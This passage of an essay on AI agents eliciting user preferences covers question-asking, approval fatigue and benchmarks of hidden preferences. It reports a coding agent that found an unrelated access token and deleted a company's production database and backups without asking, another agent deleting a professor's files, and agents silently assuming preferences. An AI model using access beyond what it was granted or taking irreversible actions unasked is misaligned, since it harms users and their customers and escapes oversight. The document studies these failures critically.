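Models can also make the opposite mistake by assuming preferences they haven't been given. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about people's rankings, including questions the rankings didn't settle. The models did much worse on these than on matched questions with a definite answer, mostly because they made assumptions about the missing information.

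In one test, the four models were given a person's ranking of individual items and had to predict which of two bundles that person would prefer. The ranking doesn't settle the choice when one bundle contains the favourite item and the other contains several good ones. All four models nearly always picked the bundle with the favourite, even when it held one item and the other held 20, and their answers seldom identified this as an assumption. If told that Ben cares more about privacy than money, an agent that reasoned this way might conclude that any gain in privacy justifies any expense, although Ben never asked for such a strict ranking.

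Hosseini and colleagues tested older models than Li and colleagues, whose test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had them answer questions rather than carry out plans. The wording probably also explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues listed asking as one of the permitted responses, whereas Hosseini and colleagues at first gave the models no hint that a question might have no answer. When they added "there is not enough information to decide" as an option, the models recognised more of the unsettled cases. But on one type of question, Claude then began choosing that option even when the rankings settled the answer. Changing the wording can thus replace one kind of error with the other, so designers need to test for both.

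### What answering does to the user's judgement

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that the answer to an agent's question affects how carefully people check the result. Calculating the value of a question leaves this out, because it assumes that the answer affects only the agent.

In one study, 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part came with a firm requirement and an open preference. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the preferences and followed the answers. For the other half, it made its recommendation without asking. The researchers planted a mistake in two of every participant's three recommendations, and each mistake broke one of the requirements. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant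 chose a lock that participants could install themselves, as they wanted, but it would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, though they didn't report trusting it more. They were also most likely to miss mistakes in the parts they had discussed. When a mistake was in one of those parts, they accepted 60% of the recommendations and pointed out 23% of the mistakes. When it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% of the recommendations and pointed out 37% of the mistakes.

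The assistant never went against an answer it had just received, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice if it did. It also can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of a better-fitting recommendation. Participants didn't have to live with the results, which may have made them less careful.

Even so, the effect could cancel much of the benefit of asking a question. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would cost the user $500. If asking a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept the mistake, as in the experiment, the expected loss rises by 0.05 × 0.13 × $500 = $3.25. That is most of the $4.50 gained by asking Dan about compression and the cloud. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system itself do extra checks on the parts of a plan it has asked about.

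### Asking rarely

When agents ask too often, people stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't surprising. But in a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

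An approval given this way tells the agent almost nothing. Suppose 2% of the commands it asks about are dangerous, and users approve every safe command and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous is:

(0.02 × 0.864) / (0.02 × 0.864 + 0.98) ≈ 1.7%

The request has interrupted the user and left the risk nearly unchanged.

Smaller studies support this. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

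An agent that learns from past behaviour could easily misread these approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Automatic approval doesn't always mean inattention, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

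### Asking often

Agents still miss most of what they could learn by asking. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested eight models with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Limiting the agents to one to three questions per task cut the burden on users by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the reward. But the agents would have earned much of that reward without asking anything. They kept 49% of the reward that questions added when limited to one question, 71% with two and 80% with three. In the shopping tasks, requests left out an average of seven requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them.

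Some models gained much more from their questions than others. In one set of telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit on questions would therefore be too loose for some agents and too strict for others.

Plaut tested 19 openly available models on tasks that included a request to delete files from a nearly full disk, and all of them tended to act at the first opportunity instead of asking. When agents instead gathered information with their tools and gave the user clear options without acting, they usually got a perfect score for safety and a high one for helpfulness.

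An agent that acts without asking can do serious harm. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. According to the founder's account in The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, the agent was doing a routine task when its login details failed to match. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the data without asking anyone. The company later restored a partial backup, but significant gaps remained.

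Answering a question would have taken the founder about a minute. But an instruction to ask might not have been enough because, as he pointed out, such instructions are only advice to the model. The token had no limits on what it could do, and the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation. An agent also can't ask about something it doesn't realise it is doing. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, apparently by accident, deleted a professor's files while working on page numbers. He recovered them only because Dropbox had copies.

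The evidence that users tire of approval requests is mostly about single commands, while the case for asking is strongest for preferences and permanent losses, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent shows them, compared with 3% of single commands, which suggests that they do read the plans. In the laptop example, an agent could compress files without asking, ask one question before using outside storage, and be unable to delete anything permanently until the user allows it for a named list of files.

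## Testing whether the agent has learned the right preferences

An agent can ask well-chosen questions and still draw the wrong conclusions from the answers. Designers can check for this in at least five ways, but an agent can do well on any one of these checks and still be wrong about something important.

Regret comes closest to measuring what matters, because it is how much worse off the user is than they could have been. But calculating it requires knowing the user's true preferences, so researchers can usually do this only for simulated users, whose preferences they wrote themselves. For a real user like Ben, whose choices conflict with the price he names, the regret depends on which of the two researchers treat as his true preference.

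Checking whether the user accepts the delivered plan requires only a yes or no, but people can accept a plan without noticing what it deletes or knowing that a much better one existed. Microsoft used SocialReasoning-Bench to test agents that arranged meetings and negotiated purchases for a user. The agents completed nearly every task, but in the negotiations most of them gave almost all the possible gain to the other side. A user told only that the purchase had gone through would have had no reason to complain.

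Designers can also hold back some of a user's choices and see whether the agent predicts them. The result depends heavily on which choices they hold back, since almost any estimate of how much Dan values his time would predict that he'd pay $1 to save a day. Accuracy counts a mistake about a $2 fee the same as a mistake about irreplaceable photographs.

The number of questions is a rough measure of how much the agent bothers people. In the user study for *CRED*, 25 people answered six queries per task under each of three methods, yet the median workload ratings for the methods were 1.83, 2.33 and 2.67. The count also doesn't measure whether the agent asked about the right things. On the shopping benchmark *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 started questioning the user almost immediately in every task. It met 88% of the requirements stated in the request but only about 70% of the hidden ones,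 and models that asked early did no better on hidden requirements than models that seldom asked.

The rate of serious unwanted side effects is the most direct measure of harm, but someone has to decide what counts as serious, and such effects may be too rare to show up in a short test. If an agent causes none in 100 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. This measure also gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing.

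### Questions the agent needed to ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's questions on recall and precision, which are better measures than the number of questions. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone whose owner has a history of 3,051 events. Each detail missing from a request is either in that history, such as the owner's usual restaurant, or available only by asking, such as the size of tonight's party. Recall is the share of the ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its questions that covered an ask-only detail it had not already asked about.

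Claude Opus 5 did best, carrying out 91.6% of the required actions, but it got only 69.4% of the user-dependent details right and got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was 44% and its precision 66%. Kimi K3 had a recall of only 16% but got 39% of the ask-only details right, so many of its correct choices were probably guesses. Scoring only the results would have made it look as if it knew the user.

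When the researchers added a step for asking questions before the task began, Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85% and its success rate from 39% to 54%. Its precision fell from 60% to 43%, so a larger share of its questions were unnecessary.

Measures of the agent's effort can mislead too. In one case from *RideWay* (2026), a rider who wanted a male driver and no smoking changed the time of a trip. A run that used five tool calls and dropped these preferences scored higher on efficiency than one that used ten and applied them to both bookings, but people preferred the longer run.

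### How a good average can hide grave harm

Suppose 1,000 people each use one of two laptop agents and then say whether the result was acceptable. One agent always moves old files to the cloud, and the other asks first, which annoys some people. For 980 of the users, cloud storage is at most a nuisance. The remaining 20 keep confidential records about patients or clients and consider any exposure a grave harm.

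| Users | Always uses the cloud | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| 980 who don't much mind outside storage | 960 accept | 930 accept |
| 20 who count it as grave harm | 0 accept | 20 accept |
| All 1,000 | 96% accept | 95% accept |

The agent that exposed the records has the higher average acceptance. Average regret would show the problem if someone had assigned a dollar cost to exposure. At $5,000 for each exposure and $20 for any other unacceptable result, the first agent costs users about $100 each on average, and the second costs them $1. But if the designer assumed that nobody minds outside storage much, the calculation would leave out the $5,000, and the first agent would have lower average regret too.

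Breaking the results down by user shows that the first agent satisfied 98% of one group and nobody in the other. But the designer must first find the second group, and a random sample of 50 of these users would include nobody from it more than a third of the time. It is safer to recruit people who are likely to object, give each of them several tasks, and report the worst results alongside the average.

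### UserBench and hidden travel preferences

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much agents find out about a user while planning a trip. GPT-4o plays a traveller who at first gives only the basic facts. The traveller's other preferences come from a list of 82, covering flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. When the agent asks a specific question, the traveller hints at the matching preference. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tight schedule. If the question is vague, the traveller asks the agent to be more specific. After three turns without progress, the traveller volunteers a preference.

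For each part of the trip, the agent chooses from about 18 options, three of which meet all the preferences. The cheapest of the three scores 1, the other two score 0.8, and everything else scores 0.

Over 471 trips, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the largest share of preferences by asking, 26.3%, or 34.3% including those the user volunteered. GPT-4o uncovered fewer but had the highest score, 0.33. When models could submit several options for each part of the trip and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. Wrong options were not penalized, so it could score well by submitting more guesses.

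Those models are now old. *UserRL* (2025) used the same travel tasks with a different interface and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with simulated users. The trained model scored 0.57, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This score also depends only on the final choice, so it doesn't show whether the trained model learned more about the traveller. Training generally worked better when the same model simulated the user in training and testing, which suggests that some of the gain came from adapting to that simulator. The researchers also tested their trained models with real people, but on two guessing games rather than travel tasks.

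### AcCoRD and preferences that emerge during the task

*AcCoRD* adapts UserBench's travel tasks and adds shopping tasks, with preferences that emerge or are relaxed partway through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the five models tested. The table gives its average scores on completed tasks, where 1 means fully satisfied.

| Type of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
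| Unstated | a shoe size the user forgot to mention | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | a non-GMO protein powder, though others would do | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | strawberry flavour, with vanilla as a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | a carbon-fibre plate in a shoe, which the user wants only after hearing about it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The agent scores highest on flexible preferences, partly because it gets some credit even when it misses one. Triggered preferences are hard because no direct question can reveal them, so the agent has to mention the right feature. Claude finished 93% of the shopping tasks and all of the travel tasks but satisfied every preference in only 26% and 21% of them, respectively. Requiring the agent to state at each step whether it was unsure about the user's preferences hardly changed the stronger models' results. But Llama 3.1 70B then asked so many questions that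 it finished only 23% of the travel tasks, down from 96%.

Some of the failures came from the simulated user, which revealed the triggered preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel even when an agent mentioned the right feature. The researchers also wrote every preference and fallback in advance, so the test includes no users like Dan, who decide what they want during the conversation.

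### How far simulated users differ from people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-Bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. Researchers could easily mistake a difference that large between two agents for progress.

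The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, which they had sorted into six levels of difficulty by the agent's success with simulated users. They measured the gap as:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human attempts at that level × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

For Americans it was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Chance probably explains part of this, because each task's simulated success rate came from only five runs, and an agent that failed all five might have succeeded on a sixth.

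The agent's overall success rate with Americans was 45.2%, but it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less reliable for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about why conversations fail. In a sample of failed conversations, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of those with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. People more often misunderstood their instructions or only partly followed them.

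In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 airline and retail tasks with 451 people and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer. The models were more polite and cooperative than people, and gave more information at the start. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

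The participants also disagreed with the automatic scoring, which checks the final state of a database. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those scored as successes. Either judgment can be wrong. For example, a customer may not notice an incorrect database entry. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same way.

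Both studies found that simulated users talk and react differently from people. But the people were acting out written instructions, so the results don't show whether simulated users have the same preferences as people. A difference in preferences could matter more for side effects, because a simulated user objects only to harms that its author wrote in or the underlying model generates.

### Users who disagree about harm

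None of these benchmarks appears to include users who disagree about harm. The hidden preferences in UserBench and *AcCoRD* are about things such as airlines, room sizes, flavours and prices. Every task in *iPrefBench* belongs to the same fictional person. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* gives each simulated user a deal-breaker, but it concerns the trip or purchase. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) has agents plan for several travellers at once, which can test conflicting wishes, but only about travel.

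A benchmark could test this by having the agent do the same task for users who differ only in which side effect they consider serious, like Ana, Ben and Carla. It would score the agent on its worst result among them, so an agent that treated all three alike would fail even if its average score was high. The data-sharing decisions that Wu, Yang and colleagues collected could provide some realistic examples of disagreement.

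### Checks to run with real users

Until such a benchmark exists, designers can test an agent on the people who will use it. One check is to repeat a comparison in another form. If Dan chose compression over the cloud, he should also say that he'd pay less than $30 to save five hours. An answer of $20 passes the check, but $45 fails it, because that implies $9 an hour and his best plan changes at $6. The agent then shouldn't rely on either figure. Some people change their answers even when the question is identical, so the designer should also repeat a few questions word for word. If rewording a question changes the answers much more often than repeating it exactly, the agent has partly learned the effect of its own wording.

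The learned trade-off should also work on new options. An agent that thinks Dan values an hour at $5 could predict ten of his choices between deliveries or train tickets and write down the predictions before he chooses. The break-even values could range from about $2 to $10 an hour. Random guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, so a score of seven or less is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything. If Dan keeps paying for speed when the agent expected him to wait, either the estimate is too low or he values travel time differently from time spent waiting for a laptop. The agent also fails the check if a default value of time predicts his choices just as well, because its questions then added nothing. In a few of the choices, the options should differ only in a side effect, such as who holds the files.

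Another check is to ask the user to predict what the agent will do. Carla could read about a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as a full disk with no internet connection, and say what she thinks the agent will do and what she would want it to do. The designer then runs the agent in that situation on a copy of her disk. If she expects it to ask her and it deletes files, the check has failed, and she shouldn't leave it unattended. If she correctly predicts a choice she doesn't want, the agent has learned the wrong preference. If the choice surprises her but she likes it, the failure is milder, because she still can't tell when she needs to supervise the agent.

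These checks mostly cover plans that people have only read about. Once a plan has run, the designer can compare the disk with a snapshot from before and review the changes with everyone who uses the files, including Carla's husband. The agent's own report isn't enough, because it would leave out effects like the broken links in Carla's spreadsheet. Even one serious harm that the agent neither mentioned nor asked about is a failure, even if Carla accepted the plan and was satisfied with the result. Since she may not look for a particular file for months, the designer should repeat the review later and keep anything the agent deleted recoverable until then.
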